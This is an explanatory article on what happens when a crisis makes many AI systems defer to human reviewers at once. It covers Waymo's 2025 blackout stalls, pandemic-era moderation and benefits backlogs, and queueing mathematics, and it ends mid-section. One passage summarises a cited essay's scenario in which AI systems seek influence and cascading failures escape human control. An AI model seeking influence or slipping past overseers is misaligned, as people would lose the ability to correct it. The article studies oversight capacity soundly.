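# When a crisis makes many AI systems defer to humans at once: overloaded review queues, rubber-stamping and ignored escalations

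## Why would many AI systems ask for human help at the same time?

Deferral is an AI system's choice to hand a decision to a person. Organisations rely on it where software decides large numbers of cases and mistakes are costly, as with insurance claims or card payments. It works when doubtful cases arrive a few at a time, but a single crisis can leave thousands of systems unsure within the same hour, with only a handful of people available to review their cases.

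### How a system hands over a case

Suppose an insurer uses an AI system to handle household claims. A customer reports a burst pipe and uploads two photographs and a plumber's bill. The system proposes paying £900 and estimates how likely that decision is to be right. If the estimate is 98%, it pays. If the bill and the photographs don't match and the estimate drops to 70%, it defers, passing the claim to a member of staff. The deferral threshold is the level of expected accuracy below which the system defers. This insurer might set it at 90%.

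Each case that reaches a person in this way is an escalation, and the person who decides it is a reviewer. Review capacity is the number of cases the reviewers can judge per hour at the care the task requires. The definition specifies care because anyone can get through more files by reading less of each. The backlog is the set of escalations waiting for a reviewer at a given moment. The insurer must also choose a default action, which is what the system does with a claim that nobody has answered by its deadline. The system might pay the claim, refuse it or keep it on hold.

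*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to get the confidence estimate from a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The model answers the same question several times, and the size of the largest group of matching answers serves as its confidence level. Answers that agree tend to be correct, but a model can also repeat the same mistake. The system therefore has to learn how often answers at each level of agreement are right, and in the paper's design it learns this only from reviewers' verdicts on the cases it defers.

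### Why safety plans lean on deferral

Learning to defer is the branch of machine learning that trains a system to choose which cases to decide itself and which to hand to people. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) presents it as a safety measure because difficult or critical decisions go to a human expert.

The case for deferring to a human is strongest when conditions change. A model's accuracy record comes from cases that resemble its training data. When new cases differ from that data, which is called distribution shift, the record becomes a poor guide to how well the model will do. The cautious rule in unfamiliar conditions is to stop and ask a human. This rule can fail because the model's confidence estimate may stay high when it should fall. When the estimate does fall, deferral moves the decision to someone who can find out what has changed.

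AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions, follow a similar pattern. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of such products, records that one deployed agent asks for clarification as needed and that its user can pause or stop it at any time. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, reproduced in part in *Constitutional adapters* (2026), gives a broader reason for keeping people involved: human oversight may help avoid extreme and unanticipated risks while other mechanisms are still being developed. That passage tells Claude not to undermine oversight, which is different from asking for help, but both depend on a person having time to look.

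Safety researchers often recommend defence in depth, which means stacking several protections so that one holds when another fails. Dung and Mai (2025) point out that its success depends on how correlated the layers' failures are. Human review is one such layer, and a crisis can overload it just as the AI systems that rely on it become less reliable.

*What failure looks like*, a 2019 essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes a darker version of this worry. A society that relies on AI systems for much of its work becomes more vulnerable during a crisis such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few automated systems fail in response to the local shock. Their failures enlarge the disturbance and push other systems further from the conditions they were trained in, so these fail too, while frightened people make mistakes of their own. Some systems in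 the essay have also come to seek influence for its own sake, which is a large part of why Christiano feared that people could not recover afterwards. But the cascade can happen without that motive, because one shock is enough if many systems depend on conditions staying normal. If the systems instead detected the change, stopped and asked for help, none would have failed yet, but people would receive all their requests at the same time.

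### One event, many doubts

AI systems can defer to humans in the same minute without communicating, because they take their inputs from the same world and one event can change the inputs to many of them. When a blackout turns off every traffic light in a district, every driverless car there faces unusual junctions. Robotaxis stalled across San Francisco during an outage in December 2025. An epidemic changes what people buy and why they go to hospital, so it can affect retail and medical systems at the same time.

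The first months of COVID-19 showed how quickly one event can disrupt many AI systems. *Our Weird Behavior During the Pandemic is Messing with AI Models* (Heaven, 2020) describes how a change in shopping habits upset algorithms that different companies used to manage stock, sell advertising and screen for fraud. In several countries, products related to COVID-19 filled the ten most popular Amazon searches in less than a week, according to the Benton Institute's summary of the article.

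Fraud screening is similar to deferral because a suspicious payment often goes to a person for checking. WatersTechnology reported in *AI Fraud Systems Frazzled by Covid-19* that banks' systems began to produce false positives as customers abandoned their old patterns. The causes could be innocent. DeepLearning.AI reported in *new behaviors derail old training* that Featurespace, which supplies fraud detection software, had to revise its models to allow for a surge in purchases of power tools and gardening supplies, which used to trigger alerts.

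*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) tracked alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used program that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The hospitals belonged to four health systems in different parts of the country. The study applied the same alert threshold everywhere and counted at most one alert per patient per day. Three weeks before a hospital's first COVID-19 case, 9% of patients triggered an alert on a given day, compared with 21% three weeks after it. Over the same period, total alerts per day across the hospitals rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, even though the number of patients fell by 35%. Two weeks later, the daily total passed 1,500. The University of Michigan switched its alerts off within a month of its first COVID-19 admission, after nurses complained that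 there were too many.

The model was alerting staff about patients, not deferring its own decisions to them. Wong and colleagues did not test whether the alerts were accurate. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and that alone could explain the higher proportion. The proportion rose at most of the larger hospitals, while the smaller ones varied. The cause made little difference to the staff who had to respond, because even correct alerts take up time.

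AI systems can all ask for human help at once even if they don't share a program. On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and then regained most of the loss within about 36 minutes. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that as prices fell, many of the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell began to hold back when safety thresholds in their own trading systems were triggered. Each firm had good reason to pause, but together the pauses left few buyers and sellers in the market, and shares in some well-known companies briefly traded at a penny or at $100,000.

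AI systems that share components are more likely to fail at the same time. Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, and Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan analysed it formally in 2021. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises their result as showing that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each user and still leave everyone worse off, because its failures are correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes the limiting case, in which institutions that use the same model have perfectly correlated errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found on three datasets that the more accurate models make similar mistakes, so buying from different suppliers may not help much.

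This research is about shared errors, so applying it to shared doubt requires an inference. The inference is small when the systems run the same model with the same deferral threshold, because similar inputs then give similar confidence levels and the systems all cross the threshold together.

Raghavan has since argued, in Hedden and Raghavan (2026), *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, that monoculture is less troubling than critics suppose. Their paper deals with fields such as hiring and lending, where one worry is that a single algorithm could shut the same person out everywhere, and they doubt that monoculture raises this risk. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argues that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions one compares. Neither argument does much to help a team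 of reviewers, who receive all the requests whether the systems are unsure because they share a flaw or because the cases really are hard.

### What this does to the numbers

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 1,000 AI systems each handle 16 cases an hour, and 20 people review the cases they escalate. On an ordinary day, each system escalates 1% of its cases. That makes 160 escalations an hour out of 16,000 cases, or eight for each reviewer.

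If each case is doubtful or clear independently of the others, the hourly count has a standard deviation (roughly, its typical distance from the average) of √(16,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 13. Nearly all hours then bring between 135 and 185 escalations. About one hour in a thousand brings 200 or more, which is one every five or six weeks of round-the-clock work. A manager who had seen only ordinary days would think that enough staff for 200 was a comfortable margin.

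Then a crisis raises the deferral rate to 6% in every system, and 960 escalations arrive in an hour. Each reviewer gets 48, or one every 75 seconds. Measured against an ordinary day's variation, this is more than 60 standard deviations above the average. Independent cases would in practice never produce such a jump, which happens here because the cases are no longer independent.

A formula shows why averages hide the danger. Write n for the number of cases in an hour and p for the deferral rate that all the systems share in that hour, which may itself change from one hour to the next. The variance of the number of escalations, which is the square of the standard deviation, is

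n × E[p(1 − p)] + n² × Var(p)

where E stands for the average over hours and Var for the variance. The part with n is the ordinary scatter. The part with n² comes from movement in the shared rate, and in a large fleet it swamps everything else. Let the rate be 1% in 99 hours out of 100 and 6% in the remaining hour. The average number of escalations barely moves, from 160 to 168, but the standard deviation jumps from 13 to about 81. A bigger fleet does not smooth this out, as it would with independent cases. Twice as many systems send twice as large a surge.

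Variety among the systems reduces the surge only to the extent that some of them stay sure of their decisions. If the crisis raised the escalation rate to 6% in a quarter of the fleet and left the rest unchanged, reviewers would still receive 360 escalations, more than double the usual load.

Theoretical work often starts by assuming that cases are independent as well. Saketos and colleagues treat the confidence and correctness of successive cases as independent draws from one fixed distribution. This assumption is reasonable on an ordinary day, but it fails in a crisis.

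### Fewer people to answer

The same event can also make reviewers unavailable. They may fall ill in an epidemic, evacuate their homes, or lose the connection they receive cases through. Chartis Research's *Fraud-busting in the new ‘normal’* noted during the pandemic that monitoring systems would pass more results to human response teams if the systems failed to adapt, and that social distancing made those teams hard to staff. In the example, losing five of the 20 reviewers would leave the other 15 with 64 escalations an hour each, or less than a minute per escalation.

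The experts who remain available may not work at their usual standard. Mou and colleagues criticise most earlier research on deferral for assuming that an expert's reliability is fixed, when fatigue and other factors change it over time. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) adds that workload and fatigue affect when experts are available. A surge of escalations increases both workload and fatigue.

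When there are more cases than reviewers can handle, a case may wait in the backlog while the problem, such as a leaking pipe, continues. A reviewer may also judge it in a fraction of the time it needs. If nobody looks at it before the deadline, the system carries out its default action, even though it was too unsure to decide the case itself.

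## When has a crisis sent people more automated cases than they could review?

In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco led Waymo's driverless cars to send remote staff more requests than they could answer promptly. The pandemic had caused similar overloads in spring 2020, when YouTube and Facebook sent home many of the people who check what their software flags, and California's unemployment office received far more claims than its staff could examine.

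### Waymo in San Francisco, December 2025

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The utility, Pacific Gas and Electric, said the main outage began at 1:09 pm, according to Smart Cities Dive. Traffic lights went dark across the affected area.

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had designed its cars to treat a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also sends a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The worker replies with advice, which the car's software can accept or reject, but does not drive the car. Each request is an escalation, and the remote worker is the reviewer.

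Waymo (2026) said in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services, that the car waits until someone deals with its request and that answers usually come promptly. A few seconds' wait at a junction does little harm, but a car that waits several minutes blocks the road.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. For the first few hours, they had no notable trouble with the dark traffic lights. Waymo began recalling cars at about 3 pm, but only because its own buildings had lost power. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above their usual level and answers slowed. Some cars remained stopped at the junctions. Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 pm and resumed them the next day, except where the power was still out.

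Three days after the outage, Waymo reported in a blog post, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. The company acknowledged that a "concentrated spike" in requests had created a backlog and that the delays had added to congestion.

#### How many cars stalled

Waymo at first would not disclose how many of its cars had stopped. At a hearing in January 2026, its lawyer argued that even this number was a trade secret, because competitors could combine it with public information to work out how heavily the company uses its fleet. The judge asked twice how that could be so, according to the transcript, CPUC's *Prehearing Conference* (2026). Three weeks later Waymo released the figure voluntarily.

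The 829 cars in the affected area made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more during those 11 hours, so many must have stopped more than once. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but the true number must be lower.

Waymo pointed out that the total includes stops caused by other drivers and ordinary congestion, as well as those caused by dark traffic signals. However, it excludes waits shorter than two minutes. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. Staff had to retrieve the rest, about 60 vehicles, though some of those had parked out of the way of traffic.

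#### What the delays did to the city

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed jointly with the city's fire, police and emergency management departments, gives the city's account. Officials identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, a stationary Waymo blocked a public transport vehicle, and one of those vehicles was delayed by 41 minutes.

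A stalled car also held up an ambulance on its way to a call. Staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services at 5:28 pm, then called again at 5:55 pm to ask when help would come. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Another Waymo blocked a fire engine heading to an active fire, and a dispatcher who called the hotline was still on hold ten minutes later.

The hotline had become a second overloaded queue. Dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 pm and 8 pm and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. One person stayed on the line for 53 minutes. Meanwhile, the emergency call centre was handling about 40% more calls than on an average day. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the mayor eventually telephoned Waymo's chief executive. The delay in answering the cars had created work for people who had no part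 in reviewing them.

The reports to the city peaked between 6 pm and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended rides. Its cars were still on the road, and the company had to park them or return them to its depots through streets that were already jammed.

SFMTA warned that its figures are probably too low, because staff put emergency work ahead of record-keeping. The figures are also hard to interpret, because a blackout delays ambulances and buses with or without robotaxis.

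#### Why the answers were slow

Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He blamed an "operational management failure," saying the company could not handle so many robotaxis needing help at once and should have suspended service as soon as they began to have trouble.

At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo said it had not stopped sooner because its protocol was to get passengers to their destinations and because the utility's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic, The Voice of San Francisco reported. The timeline gives Koopman's criticism some support, since almost an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension. But stopping at 1 pm or 2 pm would have meant withdrawing cars that were coping well, based on a forecast that they would stop coping.

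The blackout also disrupted cellular service, which may have contributed to the delays. Experts told Axios they suspected that cars had lost contact with remote staff. A Waymo spokesperson attributed the delays to the scale of the outage and "its impact on local connectivity", according to an email quoted in a San Francisco Standard article that LightSource reposted. Waymo mentioned only the volume of requests in its later blog post and its account to the commission. A weak connection would have made the surge worse, because workers who wait longer for each exchange with a car handle fewer cars per hour.

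Bryant Walker Smith, who writes on the law of automated driving, speculates in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that Waymo may also have sorted and assigned requests poorly. He has seen companies in the industry with poor systems for doing this when requests exceed the available staff. Pictures from that night showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. If the car at the back of a jam gets its answer first, it still can't move, so the worker's time is wasted.

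#### What Waymo has not disclosed

Waymo has not published the number of requests that evening, the number of remote workers on duty or the time they took to answer, and without those figures we can't choose between these explanations. San Francisco also lacks data on the length and location of each stop, because the company treats its detailed reports to the state as confidential. SFCTA noted that Waymo's representatives at the March hearing declined to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic, what ratio of remote staff to cars the company had, or when it would have more capacity.

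One staffing figure is public, but it is for a later date. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote workers worldwide were on duty at any given time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one worker for every 43 cars.

Whether 70 people would have been enough depends on how long each answer took and how closely the requests bunched together. Suppose, generously, that each of the 7,000 crossings produced one request. At 30 seconds each, answering them would take 58 hours. Five or six people could do that if the requests came evenly over 11 hours. If they all came within two hours, it would take 29 people, or 117 if each answer took two minutes.

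Other companies are no more open. In early 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven developers of driverless vehicles how often remote staff help their cars, and all seven refused to answer (*Remote Back Seat Operators*, 2026).

#### What changed afterwards

Waymo's main remedy was to have its cars request help less often. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context. A company director told the March hearing that cars no longer need to contact remote staff at dark traffic lights during a regional outage, according to Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. Waymo has also added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, which should help it react faster than it did in December, when it took an hour.

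Waymo said it had introduced the confirmations out of caution, when its fleet was much smaller. Removing them is sensible if remote workers nearly always told the cars to go ahead, but it gives up some safety to keep traffic moving if workers often told a car to wait. Waymo's public account has no figure for how often workers did so.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) addressed the telephone queue in rules it adopted in April 2026, which require companies to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. If local officials declare an emergency zone, a company also has two minutes to direct its cars to leave it. The DMV announced these requirements in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), with some provisions taking effect later than others.

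San Francisco had asked the utilities commission to go further by requiring emergency plans that grow with the size of a fleet and making companies test them in joint exercises with the city. The case is still open, and a draft ruling from September 2026, CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), covers five subjects, including airports and permit reinstatement, but not emergency planning.

Waymo acted earlier in the next large disruption. Heavy rain flooded parts of San Francisco on 18 November 2026, and several robotaxis caused traffic jams because they could not get through, according to Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). Waymo had followed the forecast and reduced its fleet in advance, then paused service at about 11 am, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). The smaller fleet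 meant fewer cars could get stuck. There is no sign that remote staff were overloaded that day.

### YouTube and Facebook in spring 2020

A review system can also fail when the number of cases stays the same but fewer reviewers are available. YouTube's software flags videos that may break its rules and normally sends them to people for review. In an ordinary quarter, these reviewers clear millions of flagged videos. When the pandemic kept many of them at home, YouTube had to decide what to do with flagged videos that nobody would check.

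YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) describes the choice the company faced. It could limit removals to what the remaining reviewers could handle, which would keep accuracy high but leave more harmful videos online, or it could let software remove videos without review and accept more mistakes. YouTube chose to remove more videos. For violent extremism and child safety, it deliberately accepted lower accuracy, and removals in those areas more than tripled.

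Total removals rose from about six million in the first quarter of 2020 to more than 11 million in the second, MyJoyOnline reported. YouTube said they had more than doubled, which slightly overstates the increase in these figures. Appeals rose from 166,000 to 325,000. YouTube reinstated 161,000 videos, about four times as many as in the previous quarter, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*. The success rate of appeals rose from 25% to 50%.

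These numbers are good evidence that accuracy fell, but we can't tell from them by how much. YouTube reinstated about 1.5% of the removed videos, which is a minimum for the error rate because the owners of more than 97% never appealed. Some owners will have known that their video broke the rules. Others may not have noticed or cared about the removal. Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020) reported that 42% of the removed videos had no views. To estimate the real error rate, YouTube would have needed people to check a random sample of removals, but it was short of reviewers.

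YouTube normally gives a channel a strike, a formal penalty, when it removes a video for breaking the rules. To soften the effect of mistakes during this period, it gave no strike for a removal that no person had reviewed, unless the software was very confident, and it moved extra staff to appeals. In effect, people went from checking decisions in advance to correcting the ones that users complained about, which is a much smaller job. Later in 2020 the company brought human moderators back, and YouGov, summarising the Financial Times, described the software as "over-zealous".

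Facebook, by contrast, acted on less content in two of the categories where it relied most on people. In its *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* (2020), the company said that with fewer reviewers, it had acted on less suicide and self-injury content on both Facebook and Instagram, and on less child exploitation content on Instagram. It said it had prioritized the most harmful material.

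On Facebook itself, the number of suicide and self-injury posts the company acted on fell from 1.7 million in the first quarter to 911,000 in the second, Gizmodo reported. The loss of reviewers can't explain the whole decline from five million at the end of 2019, since most of it came before the second quarter began. Instagram's recovery is better evidence that losing reviewers had an effect. Its total for the same category rose from 277,400 in the second quarter to 1.3 million in the third, according to Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* (2020). Over the same period, the number of pieces of child nudity and sexual exploitation content acted on at Instagram rose from 481,000 to one million.

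Facebook attributed the fall in the number of posts it acted on to the shortage of reviewers, though the fall could also mean that people posted less harmful material. Facebook's explanation is plausible because when a reviewer identifies a harmful image, software can find and remove identical or nearly identical copies. Without that reviewer's decision, many copies can stay online.

Users also lost a safeguard, because Facebook could not always offer appeals during the second quarter. Its number of appeals fell sharply while YouTube's doubled, and the fall was mostly due to people having no way to complain, rather than to greater satisfaction. The Next Web (2020) reported that Facebook also could not estimate how common violent and graphic posts were, because it had focused on removing harmful content. The reviewers had been producing the measurements as well as the decisions, so the effects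 of losing them were harder to see.

### California unemployment claims in 2020 and 2021

When California shut down businesses in March 2020, its Employment Development Department, which pays unemployment benefits, received a record number of claims. The department's software could settle straightforward online claims but passed the others to staff, such as those where it could not confirm the claimant's identity. The software followed fixed rules and used no machine learning, but the staff faced the same problem as any other reviewers.

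The California State Auditor examined the department in two January 2021 reports. Nearly half of the claims made online between March and September 2020 needed manual work. Hundreds of thousands of claimants waited more than 21 days, the department's own standard, for a first payment. Many phoned, but early in the surge the call centre answered fewer than 1% of calls. By September 2020 the backlog was about 1.6 million claims. The department then stopped taking new claims for two weeks while it introduced an automated identity check meant to reduce the number of claims needing manual work.

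The department had already relaxed other checks to get money out faster. In spring 2020 it began paying some claimants before deciding whether they were eligible. For a time it also stopped collecting the forms on which people confirm every two weeks that they are still out of work and looking for a job. The department would still have to make the postponed decisions, and some people might have to repay money they had already spent.

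The auditor also found that the department had paid about $10.4 billion on claims it later considered possibly fraudulent. The relaxed checks were only part of the reason. A new federal programme for self-employed people initially let applicants vouch for their own eligibility, and the department's defences against fraud had been weak before the pandemic. But with 1.6 million cases waiting, the department was also poorly placed to notice suspicious claims.

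### How the cases differ

The number of cases rose in San Francisco and in the California benefits office, while at YouTube and Facebook the number of reviewers fell. Either change can leave each reviewer with the same workload. In the example of 1,000 AI systems and 20 reviewers, the crisis gives each reviewer 48 escalations an hour. Reviewers would get about as many on an ordinary day, with 160 escalations an hour in total, if only three or four of them came to work.

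The cause matters more when choosing a remedy. Waymo could cut demand because thousands of its requests raised the same question about dark traffic lights, which a single instruction to the fleet could answer. YouTube had no equivalent, because its flagged videos had nothing in common except a lack of available reviewers. Many unemployment claims stalled at the same identity check, so automating that step helped, but others raised questions about a particular person's job.

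Delays also had different effects. A stationary robotaxi blocks the cars behind it, which may then need help too, so a delay can produce new cases. Delays also added work in California, where people who had heard nothing about their claims telephoned to ask. A video awaiting review does not create more work in this way, but it may do harm if it stays online. The organisations also handled unanswered cases differently. Waymo's cars stayed still, YouTube removed the video, and California paid some claims before finishing its checks.

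Waymo, YouTube and the benefits office all responded by letting software or simpler rules settle cases that people used to examine. Hiring more reviewers would have been slow because they need training before they can judge cases well. But the change reduced human review in the conditions that were supposed to call for it. The consequences are visible at YouTube because users could appeal, and in California because auditors later checked the payments. Waymo's new approach to junctions where the traffic lights are out has not yet faced a public test as large as the December blackout.

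## What happens to a review queue when cases arrive faster than people can judge them?

When cases arrive faster than reviewers can judge them, the backlog grows every hour and can take days to clear after the crisis has passed. At slower arrival rates, most cases wait briefly or not at all.

Utilisation is the number of cases arriving per hour divided by the number reviewers can judge per hour. When it is above 1, cases arrive faster than reviewers can judge them. In the example of 1,000 AI systems and 20 reviewers, suppose judging a case carefully takes five minutes. Each reviewer can then judge 12 cases an hour, so the team can judge 240. On an ordinary day, 160 escalations arrive each hour, so utilisation is 160/240, or 0.67.

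### Why waits rise before reviewers run out of time

Even at a utilisation of 0.67 some cases have to wait, because arrivals sometimes bunch together and some cases take longer than others. Call centres have long used a formula called Erlang C to estimate these waits. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a proposed design for controlling AI agents, applies it to the cases that agents escalate to people. Write λ for arrivals per hour, c for the number of reviewers and μ for the cases each can judge per hour. The average wait W, in hours, is

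W = P / (cμ − λ)

where P is the probability that a new escalation finds every reviewer busy. The bottom of the fraction is the team's spare capacity. As spare capacity shrinks towards zero, the wait grows without limit.

The formula for P is longer. Let A = λ/μ, which is the average number of reviewers that the arrivals keep busy, and let ρ be utilisation. Then, as TU Berlin's *M/M/c, M/M/1/K, and Erlang Models* sets out,

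P = X / (1 + A + A²/2! + … + Aᶜ⁻¹/(c − 1)! + X), with X = (Aᶜ/c!) × 1/(1 − ρ)

For the team of 20, the two formulas give these results:

| Escalations per hour | Utilisation | Share that must wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 0.67 | 6% | 3 seconds |
| 200 | 0.83 | 34% | 30 seconds |
| 216 | 0.90 | 55% | 83 seconds |
| 228 | 0.95 | 76% | 3.8 minutes |
| 238 | 0.99 | 96% | 29 minutes |

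An increase from 160 to 200 escalations an hour adds less than half a minute to the average wait, but an increase from 228 to 238 adds 25 minutes. So a team that looks efficient because its reviewers are nearly always busy has almost no protection against a small rise in demand.

Erlang C assumes that cases arrive independently, so it underestimates waits when one event makes many systems unsure together.

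### Above capacity, subtraction is enough

In the crisis, 960 escalations arrive each hour and utilisation is 4. The formula gives a negative wait, which is meaningless, because it describes the average wait that a queue settles to and this queue keeps growing.

When 960 cases arrive each hour and reviewers judge 240, the backlog grows by 720 an hour and reaches 2,880 after four hours. If reviewers take cases in order of arrival, the last case to arrive by then waits 2,880/240 = 12 hours. Suppose arrivals then return to 160 an hour. The backlog shrinks by only 80 cases an hour, so clearing it takes 2,880/80 = 36 hours, even with 20 people on duty day and night.

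Over those 40 hours, 9,600 cases go through the queue and wait an average of six hours. More than half of them, 5,760, arrive after the crisis has ended.

An experiment in *Cancellation Is Not Enough* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) shows how closely this arithmetic can predict recovery time. The researchers sent requests to a computer running a large language model at 2.7 times its capacity for 107 seconds, then lowered the rate to 0.6 times capacity. The surplus was 182 seconds of work at full speed, which should take about 455 seconds to clear with 40% of capacity free. When the senders did not repeat unanswered requests, normal service returned after 480 to 540 seconds.

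If half the reviewers are absent, capacity falls to 120 cases an hour, and the four-hour crisis leaves a backlog of 3,360, only a sixth more than before. If the missing reviewers return as soon as the crisis ends, the queue takes 42 hours to clear. If they stay away, it never clears, because the ordinary 160 escalations an hour already exceed what ten people can judge. The same happens if all 20 reviewers are at work but unfamiliar cases take them ten minutes each instead of five.

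Recovery time depends heavily on how much spare capacity the team has in ordinary conditions. With 25 reviewers instead of 20, the backlog would grow almost as large, reaching 2,640 cases, but the team would clear it in 19 hours instead of 36.

The reviewers could also try to keep up by spending less time on each case. With 20 people, each case would get 75 seconds instead of five minutes, and with ten people, less than 40 seconds. The backlog would disappear, but only because people were no longer reviewing with the care the task requires. To prevent this, *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for governing AI output where errors have very serious consequences, caps the time reviewers spend in each period, for example at 100 hours a week for the whole team. Cases beyond the cap wait, which is meant to replace "an invisible collapse of review quality" with a queue that everyone can see and argue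 about. The cap can't shorten the queue, though, so somebody still has to decide which cases wait.

### What a long wait does to the cases

A reviewer's answer can arrive too late to be useful. Besanson compares the expected wait with the "reversibility window", the time during which an action can still be undone without extra cost. If the wait is longer than the window, a person is formally in charge of the decision but can't influence it in time. In the paper's worked example, staff have ten minutes to rule on a purchase order of €50,000 or more.

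If reviewers take cases in the order they arrive, a new case with a ten-minute deadline will miss it once 40 cases are waiting, because the team of 20 reviewers can judge only 40 cases in that time. In the crisis the backlog grows by 12 cases a minute, so it passes 40 in less than four minutes, and it doesn't fall below 40 again until more than 35 hours after the crisis ends. For all that time, new cases with a ten-minute deadline would get no useful review.

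The information in a case can also go out of date. When a remote worker tells a robotaxi that a junction is clear, the worker is describing the junction as it was when they looked. After a long wait, a reviewer may have to gather the facts again, which takes more time.

If reviewers take cases in order of arrival, they treat trivial questions and emergencies alike. They can instead take urgent cases first. Suppose that 20% of the escalations are urgent, 30% are ordinary and 50% are minor, and that reviewers never open a case while a more important one is waiting. In each hour of the crisis, they judge all 192 urgent cases, 48 of the 288 ordinary ones and none of the 480 minor ones. When arrivals return to normal, reviewers need another six hours to work through the remaining ordinary cases, so nobody opens a minor case for ten hours. Strict priority changes which cases wait but doesn't reduce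 the total waiting, and the last of the minor backlog still clears 36 hours after the crisis.

Reviewing urgent cases first also relies on the labels being right. The team can judge 240 cases an hour, a quarter of the 960 that arrive. If a crisis causes systems to mark more than a quarter of their escalations as urgent, the urgent queue overloads too. A minor case may also become serious during a ten-hour wait.

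A queue may also have a maximum length and turn new cases away once it is full, which limits the wait for the cases it accepts. With room for 500, the example queue would fill in 42 minutes, and no case would wait much longer than two hours. For the rest of the crisis it would refuse three out of every four escalations, about 2,400 in total. Those cases still need a decision, and whoever sent them may submit them again.

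### When an overload outlasts its cause

When too many people called California's unemployment office at once, a recorded message told them to call back later. In the five weeks from 29 March 2020, the office received 61.6 million calls, and staff answered 0.4% of them, according to the call data in the California State Auditor's *Employment Development Department*. About 1.13 million different people called each week, making about 11 calls each on average.

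By September the office had more than 1,000 full-time equivalent staff on the phones, up from 222 in April. The number of weekly callers had fallen by 43% and the number of calls by 82%, leaving between three and four calls per caller. Much of the earlier load had therefore been repeat calls. The auditor did not test the data in detail and could not say how reliable it was, but the change is too large for small errors to explain.

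Aguir, Karaesmen and colleagues (2004), in *The impact of retrials on call center performance*, derived a formula for these repeats. If a share q of the people who fail to get through try again each time, then in the long run

repeat calls per hour = q/(1 − q) × (first calls per hour − calls answered per hour)

If a queue receives 960 first requests an hour and reviewers answer 240, then 720 go unanswered. If half of all failed requests, including failed repeats, are tried again, repeats add 720 requests an hour. At 90%, they add 6,480. The number stays finite because people eventually give up, but an AI system stops retrying only if its designers set a limit.

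Aguir and colleagues worked on a problem at a European telephone company whose records did not distinguish repeat calls from first calls. A manager who sees only the total will mistake repeat calls caused by last week's staff shortage for new demand. An organisation that counts escalations without recording which case each one belongs to could make the same mistake.

Repeats can keep a queue overloaded after the original cause has gone. In computing, Bronson and colleagues (2021) named this pattern "metastable failure" in *Metastable failures in distributed systems*. A temporary shock, such as a burst of traffic, triggers a reaction that creates more work, and the extra work keeps the system overloaded after the shock ends.

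*Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) simulates a server that can handle ten requests a second and normally receives 9.5. A sender that gets no answer within nine seconds asks again, up to three times. The researchers raised the arrival rate to 20 a second for 200 seconds and then returned it to 9.5, but the queue was still full ten minutes later. About 100 waiting requests are enough to cause this, because the server needs ten seconds to get through them, and by then each sender has stopped waiting and asked again. The server stays busy, but nearly all its answers go to requests that the senders have abandoned.

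When the researchers reduced arrivals to eight a second, the queue recovered quickly. Standard queueing models without repeats recover whenever utilisation falls below 1, so they don't get stuck in this way.

The queue in the running example can also stay overloaded after the crisis ends. Suppose an AI system resends its case after each hour without an answer, up to three times, and reviewers treat every request as a new case. The backlog is 12 hours long when the crisis ends, so every new case misses its one-hour limit. The 160 new cases an hour become 640 requests an hour, and with a capacity of 240, utilisation is 2.67.

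Fewer repeats than that can keep the queue overloaded. It stays overloaded as long as ordinary utilisation multiplied by the average number of requests per case is at least 1. For this team, 1.5 requests per case would be enough, while a team that normally runs at a utilisation of 0.9 would reach the limit at about 1.11.

#### Which parts carry over to people

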